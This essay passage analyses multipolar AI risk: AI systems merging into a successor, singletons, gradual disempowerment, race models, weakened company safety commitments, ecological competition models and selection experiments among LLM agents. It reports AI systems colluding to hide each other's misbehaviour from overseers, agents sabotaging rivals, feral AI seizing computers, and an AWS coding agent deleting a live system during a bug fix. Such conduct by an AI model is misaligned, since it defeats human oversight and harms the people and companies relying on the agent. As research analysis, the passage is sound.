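A and B could avoid relying on each other's promises by building a successor together, C, designed to spend 60% of its resources on A's goal and 40% on B's. They would then hand over everything they have to C and shut down. In the example with 400 units at stake, A's goal would receive 240 and B's would receive 160, compared with 230 and 150 from fighting. A could not use its later strength to break the deal, because A would no longer exist. C might do even better by finding projects that served both goals.

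Merging still requires a lot of trust at the start. A and B would have to check that C really had the agreed goals, which is difficult if C is a neural network. They would also have to hand over their resources without giving either one a chance to attack partway through. Transferring a little at a time would limit the damage if one of them cheated. An AI system that objected to shutting down, even when doing so would serve its goal, would not accept such a deal.

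If every powerful party joined such a merger, the result would be a singleton, a single top authority. It could punish anyone who broke an agreement, like the sheriff the two gunslingers lacked. Bostrom describes several ways a singleton might form. One party might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to stop others from catching up. All advanced cultures might come to accept the same basic values. Or support for a singleton might grow as coordination problems became more serious, perhaps after a catastrophic war.

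He also describes a gradual route that depends on self-interest. Suppose some agents adopt a code that requires them to favour others who follow it. If enough agents join and can monitor and punish violations, outsiders will do better by joining too. The code could then spread to everyone, even if no agent had ever been strong enough to conquer the rest.

Bostrom thinks that better surveillance and reliable lie detection would make a singleton easier to form, while wider use of cryptography might make some kinds harder. The transition could be dangerous, because a party that expected to lose influence under a singleton might fight to prevent it, for the same reason that B fought before A became stronger. A singleton might also remain stable forever once formed, so everyone would have reason to care about the terms of joining.

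### Deals that leave people out

A deal can benefit everyone who makes it and still harm other people. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of shops that promise to match their competitors' prices. These conditional commitments can lead all the shops to charge customers the price a monopolist would, because no shop can win customers by charging less.

AI systems could also use binding agreements to collude against the people they work for. In simulations, agents have already colluded without being instructed to. Duclaux and colleagues model this danger with a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperation" can represent two AI systems agreeing to stay silent when they are supposed to report each other's misbehaviour. The transparency that helps AI systems avoid conflict can then make it harder for people to oversee them.

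People might also be unable to join the most reliable deals. They have no source code for others to inspect, and they may be worse than AI systems at checking whether another system will keep an agreement. People could still offer things that AI systems need, or make commitments through laws and institutions. But in Fearon's model, each party's share depends on what it could gain by fighting and how much a fight would harm the others.

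Suppose that people hold 100 units of computing power, and that AI systems A and B have settled their differences and now act together. If people would win a fight with probability 0.1, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting, whoever won, then people can expect 0 units from a fight and the AI systems can expect 80. A peaceful settlement could therefore leave people with anything from 0 to 20 units. If people could raise the AI systems' losses from fighting from 10 units to 40, the most people could keep would rise to 50, but a settlement could still leave them with nothing.

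## The case that competing companies and states are enough to erode control

In the last example, people still had 100 units of computing power to bargain with. Some researchers worry that people will give up that kind of bargaining power long before any AI system demands it. Companies and governments hand work and decisions to AI systems because rivals that do so get ahead. Even if no AI system has goals of its own, this could continue until people have little say in what happens.

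### Processes that continue whoever fills each role

Andrew Critch, one of the researchers behind DupocBot, made this argument in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends to continue even if something distracts one of the participants, and it doesn't much matter who does which job. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. It can even be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to persuade one member to stay away.

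His main story describes a "production web". Software companies sell AI assistants that recommend more profitable business decisions, and managers find the assistants can do nearly all of their work. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated ones, in industries such as construction and utilities, trade with one another until they need nothing from anyone else, and they replace their remaining workers. Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to argue in court that the companies are harming consumers. The companies also stop using banks because banks are too slow, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. By the time people are sure the companies no longer serve them, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

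Critch then describes variations on the story. In one, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries attract companies with looser rules, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. The ending is the same because companies are under the same pressure to produce more. Fixing or closing one company would therefore achieve little if others could take its place. Critch recommends reducing that pressure and building AI systems that strongly prefer not to push people aside.

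These stories don't quite show that competition is enough, because in all of them training has given the AI systems opaque objectives that differ from what people want. If the systems served their companies' shareholders instead, the companies could still compete and automate completely, but the profits would go to people, who would have no reason to spend them on destroying their own water supply. Competition would then determine how much companies automate, but not how the resulting wealth is used. This is a good objection as long as people still own the companies and can tell whether the systems are serving them, though it is less reassuring for people who own no shares.

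### How institutions could stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make a version of the argument that relies less on faulty AI systems. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and these institutions can't function without people's work and cooperation. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that didn't depend on people in this way.

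In the economy, people have influence because others pay for their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to labour. If AI systems do most jobs better and more cheaply, people will lose their main source of income, and companies will have less reason to produce what people want. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers that have few equivalents for AI. And if companies and students expect AI to take over a skill, they will stop investing in that skill, which makes AI more likely to take it over.

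Culture could once spread only from person to person, so beliefs and customs that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now create ideas and pass them on, so a harmful idea might persist among them even without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, an emotionally volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could slip into the same character after a few lines of prompting.

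Governments need people's consent, or at least their cooperation, because citizens pay taxes and serve as police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-powered state to a "rentier state", which is funded mainly by sources such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to its citizens. If AI companies provided most of the tax revenue and AI systems did most of the policing, citizens might still vote, but a government would risk much less by ignoring them.

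People could lose influence while growing richer. If the economy grew tenfold while consumer spending fell from 70% to 14% of it, people could buy twice as much as before, but the share of the economy directed by their purchases would be one-fifth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

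The obvious remedy, taxing AI profits and sharing the money, would leave people dependent on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that attempts to protect people in one area can often shift the burden to another in this way. Companies that profit from AI would also have more money to influence laws and public opinion.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In it, people lose their jobs and influence, yet they hardly organise against this and governments don't change course. Past technologies met far more resistance. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

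Kulveit and colleagues doubt that resistance would succeed once AI systems could predict and suppress protests. A strike works only while employers need the strikers, so people have the most power to resist early on, when they have lost the least and may not see a reason to act. But Jedlička points out that people also react to what they expect. A healthy bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of losing control to AI could similarly provoke opposition while opposition still works. Jedlička nevertheless expects serious social conflict and doesn't assume that it will end well.

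### A race in which safety costs speed

Neither argument gives a way to calculate how much danger competition adds. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016; first circulated in 2013) offers a simple model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
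- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival. It runs from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the losing teams' precautions make no difference. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

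Suppose no team knows how capable it or any other team is. They all choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains d × s × e/µ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by d, so it loses d/n on average. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(e × n), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(e × n), or zero if µ is at least e × n.

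The table shows the risk when µ is 1, so that the largest possible gap in capability equals what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
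| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Reducing enmity always lowers the risk in the model, and having fewer teams usually does too. The exception is when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ at 5 and enmity (e) at 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams but about 1.3% for five.

The risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about their capabilities. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team can choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. At that level, the second team would rather lose than take the risk needed to overtake it. When e is 1, a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. A close race is therefore much more dangerous than one with a clear leader.

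The model shows that teams can choose to run a large risk even though they would lose everything they hoped to win if a disaster happened. But its percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure µ for real AI development. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down and that nobody punishes recklessness.

### When losing control costs money

Legal liability would greatly reduce the risk. Suppose a team that causes a disaster must also pay a penalty as large as the prize for success. With µ and e at 1 and no team knowing any capabilities, the same calculation gives a risk of zero instead of 50% for two teams, and 30% instead of 80% for five. But a penalty can't deter a team that expects nobody to be left to collect it after a disaster.

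Liability is more practical for smaller accidents. Suppose that checking its agents' decisions costs a company $5 million a year. Without the checks, there is a 2% chance each year of an accident that does $400 million of damage, $100 million of it to the company. The company's expected loss is only $2 million a year, so it saves money by not checking, even though the expected damage to everyone is $8 million. If the law makes it pay for all the damage, it will check. But if the company is worth only $200 million, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $4 million and it still has no financial reason to check.

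Companies already have some reason to keep control of their agents, because accidents can hurt them directly. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025. The agent chose to delete the live system and rebuild it as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. A company that lets this happen often will lose customers to a more careful one. Competition can reward safety, as Boudry and Friederich argued from the record of airlines.

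An outage is hard to miss, though, and the company pays for much of it. Bollinger and colleagues also found a slower way to lose control. As agents prove useful, the people responsible for them read their work less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually give them authority nobody meant to hand over. This may save the company money for years. Market pressure against agents that fail doesn't address the main worry of Kulveit and colleagues, which is agents that succeed.

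People could also set up competition that favours safety. Critch stresses that some agent-agnostic processes are good, and he supports a proposal for organisations to compete to provide the best AI regulation. A government would still need to set the goals of such a market and keep companies from choosing the most lenient regulator.

### What competition has done to developers' commitments

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that AI companies would discard their voluntary safety policies once these became inconvenient. Training a leading model can cost billions of dollars, and they argued that investors would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. The essay *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents later events as confirmation of their prediction.

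Anthropic provides the clearest test of this argument. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that the company's original policy, from September 2023, required it to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

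Anthropic also gave reasons other than competition when it announced the change. It said that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It also feared that no company could meet some of the later requirements alone, such as protecting a model from the most capable foreign intelligence services. By its own account, it had not yet faced a situation in which it would have to stop while less careful rivals carried on. Anthropic gave up a promise that it expected to become hard to keep, which is weaker evidence that competition erodes control than releasing a model that the promise would have blocked.

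eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that an expert panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or removed commitments to pause on their own. The panel was grading companies for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. It gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for efforts to prevent loss of control over increasingly capable systems, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell comments that "the capabilities race has become more extreme".

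Some of the commitments that remain depend on what rivals do. OpenAI has a clause that lets it lower its standards if a rival releases a dangerous model first, according to The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026). Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it has a significant lead or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such a case too. The condition about having a lead resembles the race model with public information, in which a leader can take more precautions when it is further ahead. Anthropic's promise doesn't cover the most dangerous case, a close race against careless rivals. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but doesn't promise to.

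Rivalry has also spread some safety measures. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies later added filters against help with biological weapons, as Anthropic had. Anthropic found that it could introduce stronger safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require leading developers to publish safety frameworks. So far, companies have been willing to copy measures that let them keep releasing models, while promises to stop have fared much worse. This fits the view that competition limits what companies will do for safety, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that it drives safety down to nothing.

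A more direct challenge to this view came on September 12, 2026, when the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The statements followed an Anthropic researcher's resignation and public warning. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that any of these companies could slow down at any time. They say the obstacles are competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and a White House that doesn't want to lose its lead over China.

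Statements are easy to make, but Huamani and Chan report that OpenAI also said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Putting off a chance to raise money suggests that competitive pressure doesn't determine everything a company does, but it doesn't show whether a company would hold back its models for long if its rivals were catching up.

### Whether AI systems take the competition over

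Hendrycks and his critics disagree about what AI systems will become. This argument starts instead from rivalries that already exist among companies and states, so it doesn't require predicting that competition will begin. The remaining uncertainty is whether people will keep making the important decisions as those companies and states compete.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans can gradually lose influence even if every AI system does exactly what its immediate user asks. For example, each company may want its own agent to negotiate faster than people can follow, even though none of them wants an economy that people can't follow.

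People would not be safe just because AI systems settled their disputes peacefully. In Critch's fastest version of the production web, automated organisations build factories that build more factories. Three of these organisations avoid a war by dividing the Earth and the space above it into three sectors, but people still lose the resources they need to live.

If this view is right, researchers need to track how people and AI systems divide decisions, as well as test individual models for power-seeking. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, how much money these systems spend without supervision, and their share of economic output. The first would be easy to mismeasure, because a manager who approves every recommendation without reading it still appears in the company's records as the person who decided.

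## What ecology says about rivals for the same resource

Competition can end with one winner, several survivors, or former rivals joined into a single unit. Ecologists have studied all three outcomes in living things, but their findings apply to AI only where AI systems share the feature that produced that outcome in nature.

### When rivals can coexist

Ecologists often begin with equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s and 1930s. The equations don't depend on anything biological, and *Resource competition and technological diversity* applies them to technologies that replace one another. The textbook chapter *Direct competition and mutualism* gives a version equivalent to this one:

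dN1/dt = r1 × N1 × (K1 − N1 − a12 × N2) / K1

dN2/dt = r2 × N2 × (K2 − N2 − a21 × N1) / K2

- N1 and N2 are the numbers of individuals in species 1 and species 2. dN1/dt and dN2/dt are the rates at which those numbers change.
- r1 and r2 are the growth rates per individual when there is plenty of room.
- K1 and K2 are the carrying capacities, meaning how many of each species the environment can support if the other is absent.
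- a12 is the burden that one member of species 2 puts on species 1, compared with the burden of one more member of species 1. a21 is the burden that one member of species 1 puts on species 2, measured in the same way.

Macmillan's *The theory of competition is an extension of logistic growth models* explains that if, for example, one squirrel uses as much of the shared resources as half a rabbit, its burden on rabbits is 0.5. For AI, N1 and N2 could be the numbers of running copies of two families of agents, and K1 and K2 the numbers of copies of each family that customers would pay for if the other didn't exist.

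Suppose an environment can support 100 of species 1 or 80 of species 2, and each individual limits the other species' growth half as much as its own species' growth. Growth stops when N1 = 100 − 0.5 × N2 and N2 = 80 − 0.5 × N1, so the populations settle at 80 and 40. The total of 120 is more than either species could reach alone, because they use partly different resources. If each individual instead limits both species equally, species 1 grows to 100 and leaves no room for species 2, which dies out.

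Both species survive if K1 > a12 × K2 and K2 > a21 × K1, because each can then increase when it is rare and its rival is at carrying capacity. This means each species must limit its own growth more than it limits its rival's. The growth rates r1 and r2 don't appear in the condition, so multiplying faster doesn't guarantee long-term survival.

A burden can also be negative, which means one species helps the other. In the table, the capacities stay at 100 and 80, and only the burdens change.

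| Burden of species 2 on species 1 | Burden of species 1 on species 2 | Where the numbers settle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 80 and 40 | Both survive |
| 1 | 1 | 100 and 0 | Species 1 drives out species 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 100 and 0, or 0 and 80 | Starting numbers decide |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | about 187 and 173 | Mutualism, in which each helps the other |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 48 and 104 | Parasitism, in which species 2 gains at species 1's expense |

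### Competitive exclusion

Under the competitive exclusion principle, two species that depend on exactly the same limited resource can't coexist indefinitely, because even a slight advantage lets one replace the other. The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause provided the classic evidence in the 1930s with *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that he grew in tubes of bacteria and yeast. According to Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, all three species he used did well alone. *P. caudatum* died out when it shared a tube with *P. aurelia*, which also ate mainly floating bacteria, but survived alongside *P. bursaria*, which ate mainly yeast.

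The species that is stronger early in a contest may not be stronger later. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster, while *P. aurelia* was more resistant to waste products. Similarly, the AI system that spreads fastest while new customers are plentiful may not be the one that lasts once the market is full.

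A rival can also win by interfering directly. Gérard, Owen and colleagues (2024), in *In vitro competition between two transmissible cancers*, grew cells from two contagious cancers that kill Tasmanian devils. Grown alone, the newer cancer multiplied nearly twice as fast as the older one but reached only about half as many cells. When they shared a dish, the newer cancer won. It had no such effect when a membrane separated the cells but let small molecules pass, which suggests that it won by pressing on the older cancer's cells rather than by using up their food. An AI agent could likewise displace a rival either by serving customers better or by sabotaging the rival's work.

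Competitive exclusion applies to AI systems only if the same shortage limits both families and nothing else stops the stronger one from spreading. In nature, something else often stops it. *Synthetic Ecosystems* notes that rivals may avoid exclusion if they spread only locally. That would protect few AI systems, since people can copy software to another continent in minutes. *Multi-species coexistence in Lotka-Volterra competitive systems with crowding effects* finds that several rivals can survive if growth becomes especially difficult at high density. Competition law, or customers who don't want to depend on one supplier, could have a similar effect on AI.

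### Dividing the work

Butler's watches never replaced clocks, partly because a wall clock serves a whole room. Ecologists would say that the two occupy different niches, or roles. *Species competition* explains that models usually assume stronger competition between species with more similar niches.

Agents that write code and agents that translate contracts have different niches even if they run on the same chips. Their owners pay for the chips with money from customers. Once there are enough coding agents, another one earns little, so its owner won't outbid the owner of a translation agent that still has customers waiting. Each kind of agent limits its own growth before it limits the other's, which is what coexistence requires. Feral AI that spread by taking over unguarded computers would not need customers, so this protection would disappear, and the lineage best at taking computers could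 exclude the rest.

Niches also offer less protection when rivals can enter them quickly, as AI systems can when developers redesign them. Suppose 80 coding agents and 40 translation agents coexist, and each agent takes up as much room as half an agent of the other kind. The coding agents' developer then teaches them to translate, so each now takes up as much room as 0.9 translation agents. At their full capacity of 100, the coding agents take up room for 90 translation agents, but there is only room for 80. The translation agents die out, even though they translate as well as before.

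A specialist could still survive if versatility has drawbacks. Customers might keep using a small translation model that is much cheaper to run than a general one, however many new skills the general model acquires.

### Arms races

Rivals that overlap heavily have more to gain from harming each other. Suppose each species burdens the other twice as much as it burdens itself. Their populations balance at 20 for species 1 and 40 for species 2, but the slightest change leads to one of them dying out. If species 1 doubles its effect on species 2, the balance point moves to about 9 and 46, so species 1 can win from a much smaller starting share. *Direct competition and mutualism* calls this an arms race, because the more harm a rival does, the more a species depends on its own ability to suppress that rival.

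The same thing would happen among AI systems if harming rivals helped a system spread and the rivals could respond in kind. People can often prevent a system from benefiting from such harm, for instance by suing a company whose agent sabotages a competitor's. People also intervene when animals compete. *Modeling species co‐occurrence effects to inform invasive barred owl management* adapts the Lotka-Volterra equations to help managers limit an invasive owl so that its rival, the northern spotted owl, can recover.

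### Partners and parasites

Two kinds of AI agent would be mutualists if, for example, one wrote software and the other tested it, so that more agents of either kind created more work for the other. In the table, mutualism roughly doubles both populations. But the partnership would last only while each kind needed the other, and it would end if a developer built one agent that did both jobs well.

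Partnerships and parasites emerged in software long before Tierra. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) repeats experiments that Nils Aall Barricelli began in 1953 at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. His "organisms" were numbers in a row of 512 cells. Each number copied itself a fixed distance to the left or right, and it could make extra copies if it landed where another number had just been. Some numbers formed groups that copied themselves together. Others became parasites that could multiply only next to a host, and the host sometimes died.

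Barricelli later had organisms that were competing for the same place play a strategy game to decide which would reproduce, and over time they got better at it. As in the breeder scenario, a person chose what they competed at.

### How rivals become parts of one organism

Former rivals sometimes become so dependent on one another that they reproduce only as a unit. Biologists call this a major transition in individuality, and Müller and colleagues ask whether evolvable AI could begin one. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) distinguishes two kinds. In a fraternal transition, relatives join together, as single cells did when they formed the first multicellular organisms. In an egalitarian transition, different organisms join, as two microbes did to form the complex cells from which all animals and plants descend.

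Joining together doesn't end competition, as cancer shows. But a body's cells usually have little to compete over, because they descend from a single cell and share nearly all their genes. Most can pass those genes on only by helping the body reproduce. Inheritance from one parent can also prevent conflict. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, normally come from one parent, and Rainey argues that mixing two parents' mitochondria would probably cause conflicts that harm the offspring.

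Rainey describes an experiment in which selection among groups overcame competition within them. Each of 60 wells held a mixture of red and green fluorescent bacteria, which were identical except that they differed in colour and the green ones grew faster. Every 48 hours the experimenters discarded half of the mixtures and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose at random, the green bacteria had taken over completely after 35 rounds. When they kept the mixtures closest to half red and half green, both colours survived. Rainey expects that bacteria under such selection would eventually evolve ways to keep the mixture stable by themselves, but this prediction comes from models, not the experiment.

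Copies of an AI model may be better candidates for a fraternal transition than people are. Rainey thinks human groups are very unlikely to become anything like beehives, because their members differ genetically and would gain by breaking costly rules. Copies of a model can share the same goals, and a developer can check that their files are identical. They would also need to belong to groups that reproduce as groups. A company could arrange this by copying or deleting whole teams of agents based on each team's results. This would favour loyalty to the team, which would protect people only if the company also judged teams by how they treated everyone else.

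### People and AI as one evolutionary unit

Rainey mainly proposes that people and AI systems could go through an egalitarian transition together. If a law required everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy the contents of theirs to their children's, each person and device would pass on their traits as a pair, and selection could favour some pairs over others. This would work only if the differences between families' AI systems lasted for generations and affected how many children people had. Current AI is a poor match because developers replace models within months and millions of people use the same ones, though personal data and settings might last longer. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, which introduces the journal issue containing Rainey's paper, calls this line of enquiry more speculative than the others in the issue.

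Rainey and another evolutionary biologist, Michael Hochberg, later proposed a version in which the AI doesn't reproduce. Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) reprints the opening of their article, which describes a hypothetical AI system spread throughout society that lasts because it is good at coordinating people. In this scenario, people might provide reproduction and energy while AI handled the information (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, 2025).

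Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, adds that such a system could change which people do well without forming a new evolutionary individual with them. To form one, the combination of people and AI would have to reproduce. Companies might do this sooner than families. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and decision-making in an AI system, someone could copy the system to a new site and hire people to work with it. The new company would resemble its parent, and competition would favour companies that reproduced reliably. Rainey expects these companies to tend to hire and keep people who complied with the AI system's routines. This process could happen much faster than one involving families because it doesn't depend on how often people have children.

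People would not necessarily be in charge of the result, even though they made the AI. When the two ancient microbes merged, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondria, which lost most of their genes. Hochberg, quoted by the Max Planck Institute, says such a change needn't be threatening, since in many of life's transitions the parts lost their autonomy but formed more stable kinds of organisation. However, if people are the parts, a stable whole could still be bad for them.

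*When does a tool become part of an individual?* (Max Planck Society, 2026) stresses that Rainey's later paper only sets out how to recognise a merger and doesn't predict one. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) adds that a combination of people and AI could evolve as a unit without thinking as one.

### Where people stand

People and AI systems can compete for the same electricity, land or jobs. They can also be partners, with each doing better because of the other, which is possible now while AI systems still need people to build chips and maintain data centers.

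People would be hosts to AI systems that lived off them and harmed them. The Tasmanian devil is host to cancers that began as devils' own cells and became independent lineages that spread from animal to animal. Devil numbers fell by 68% over 25 years, but devils appear to be evolving defences, and Gérard and colleagues cite recent models in which devils survive alongside the older cancer. A parasite that wiped out its only host would die too, but that wouldn't protect people from AI systems that could run their own power plants and factories.

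At present, people are also much of the habitat in which AI systems spread, because their choices determine which systems keep running. The argument that people breed AI systems depends on this. But AI systems change their habitat, as living things do. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) points out that text written by models becomes training data for later models, and that code they write becomes infrastructure. The more of their environment AI systems create, the less their spread will depend on human preferences alone.

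### How to tell whether AI systems exclude one another

If an AI system disappeared, that wouldn't show that a rival had excluded it. Grey squirrels are replacing red squirrels in the United Kingdom, and *Interacting populations 1*, a chapter in a University of Sheffield textbook, notes that a virus, squirrelpox, plays a significant role alongside competition for food. Similarly, an AI model may disappear because its developer switched it off to save money.

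Gause could identify exclusion because he grew each species both alone and with a rival. Researchers could make a similar comparison if two families of agents were available separately in some markets and together in others. If one family excluded the other, the excluded family would decline towards zero only in the shared markets, even though its price, quality and support were the same everywhere. If the families were dividing niches, both would last in the shared markets, and their work would differ more there than in markets where each was alone.

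A more direct test would be to put a few copies of one family into a market that the other already fills. Suppose 5 copies of the second family join 100 copies of the first, and would grow by 10% a week with unlimited room. With burdens of 0.5, they would initially grow by about 3% a week, since 10% × (80 − 5 − 50) / 80 ≈ 3%. With equal burdens, they would initially shrink by about 3% a week. If each family could grow from a few copies in a market full of the other, the two families could probably coexist.

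If the newcomers shrank, researchers could repeat the test, letting the two families draw on the same budget but not affect each other's work, much as the membrane separated the devils' cancers. If the newcomers then grew, interference had probably caused the earlier decline. If they still shrank, the other family was probably better at winning the shared budget. Developers would have to leave both families unchanged during the test, because a new version of either one could alter the burdens.

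## Experiments on selection among AI agents

Hendrycks and his critics agree that selection spreads the traits that get copied most, but they disagree about whether it will spread harmful traits that nobody chose. For a long time, both sides argued mostly from examples of animals, companies and simulated organisms. Researchers have now started to put AI agents under competitive pressure and measure how they change.

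Researchers in this area use "evolve" for three different processes. Suppose a company runs 100 AI sales agents and finds after a year that most of them exaggerate. The company may have dropped the agents that sold least and copied those that sold most, so that the population changed even though no single agent did. This is selection among agents. Each agent may instead have reviewed its failed sales and changed its own approach, which is adaptation. Or the developer may have trained the underlying model on the pitches that sold best. Customers would see the same exaggeration in each case, but the company would need a different remedy. Only experiments on selection among agents test Hendrycks's claim directly, because selection can work even if no agent learns or wants anything.

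### A market for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents could not adapt. In each run, 20 agents answered arithmetic questions, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), for 25 rounds. They all used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

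Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, wrong answers carried no fine, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the experimenters removed it. To create a replacement, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

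The agents had no information about what the market rewarded or the risk of bankruptcy. They had no memory of earlier rounds and received no feedback, so they couldn't plan to survive. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the market's rules either.

The experimenters ran each market ten times. Fining errors raised average accuracy from 37% to 94%. Charging for tokens cut the average answer from 309 tokens to 160. Accuracy also fell, from 37% to 10%, even though this market paid the same for right and wrong answers. By the end, prompts in the market with fines included instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", and one prompt in the token market began "You are a silent calculator".

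Selection was strong in both markets. In the market with fines for errors, an agent with 37% accuracy lost an average of 215 units per round, so it would typically go bankrupt within about five rounds. An agent needed 80% accuracy to break even. In the token market, an agent had to answer in 100 tokens or fewer to avoid losing money. In the last round, the average answer was still longer than that, so accuracy might have fallen further if the experiment had continued.

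In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from one of the 20 founders. The experimenters had fixed the population at 20, so one lineage could grow only if others shrank, and the result is not clear evidence of competitive exclusion. The agents never traded or communicated with each other.

### Traits that change together

Biologists call traits correlated if they tend to change together because of a shared cause. Language models are usually better at arithmetic when they write out the steps, so a prompt that makes answers shorter also tends to make them less accurate. Across the experiment's 1,751 agents, the correlation between length and accuracy was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was almost as strong among agents that weren't under selection, which suggests that the model caused it rather than the markets.

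Inaccuracy therefore spread without helping any agent survive, so its spread doesn't meet Godfrey-Smith's stricter condition for natural selection. The Price equation still applies, because it requires only that the trait be correlated with fitness.

This makes it harder to control agents through incentives. To predict what a market will produce, you need to know which other traits will change along with the one it rewards. Researchers already knew that length and accuracy were linked in language models, but other links may be harder to foresee. Pilgrim and colleagues cite models that became broadly misaligned after researchers trained them to write insecure code.

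Correlated traits can also help people. OpenAI found that training a model to be truthful and accept correction in realistic situations improved its results on several other alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but the effect was much weaker in the other models they tried. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

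### What happened without selection

Rewriting prompts might change the agents even if none had an advantage. To check this, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral condition without payments, charges or bankruptcy. Each round, they replaced two randomly chosen agents with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, and the average answer grew from 310 to 383 tokens. Neither change was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests, but there were only ten runs. They don't rule out that the rewriting model tends to produce prompts that encourage fuller answers.

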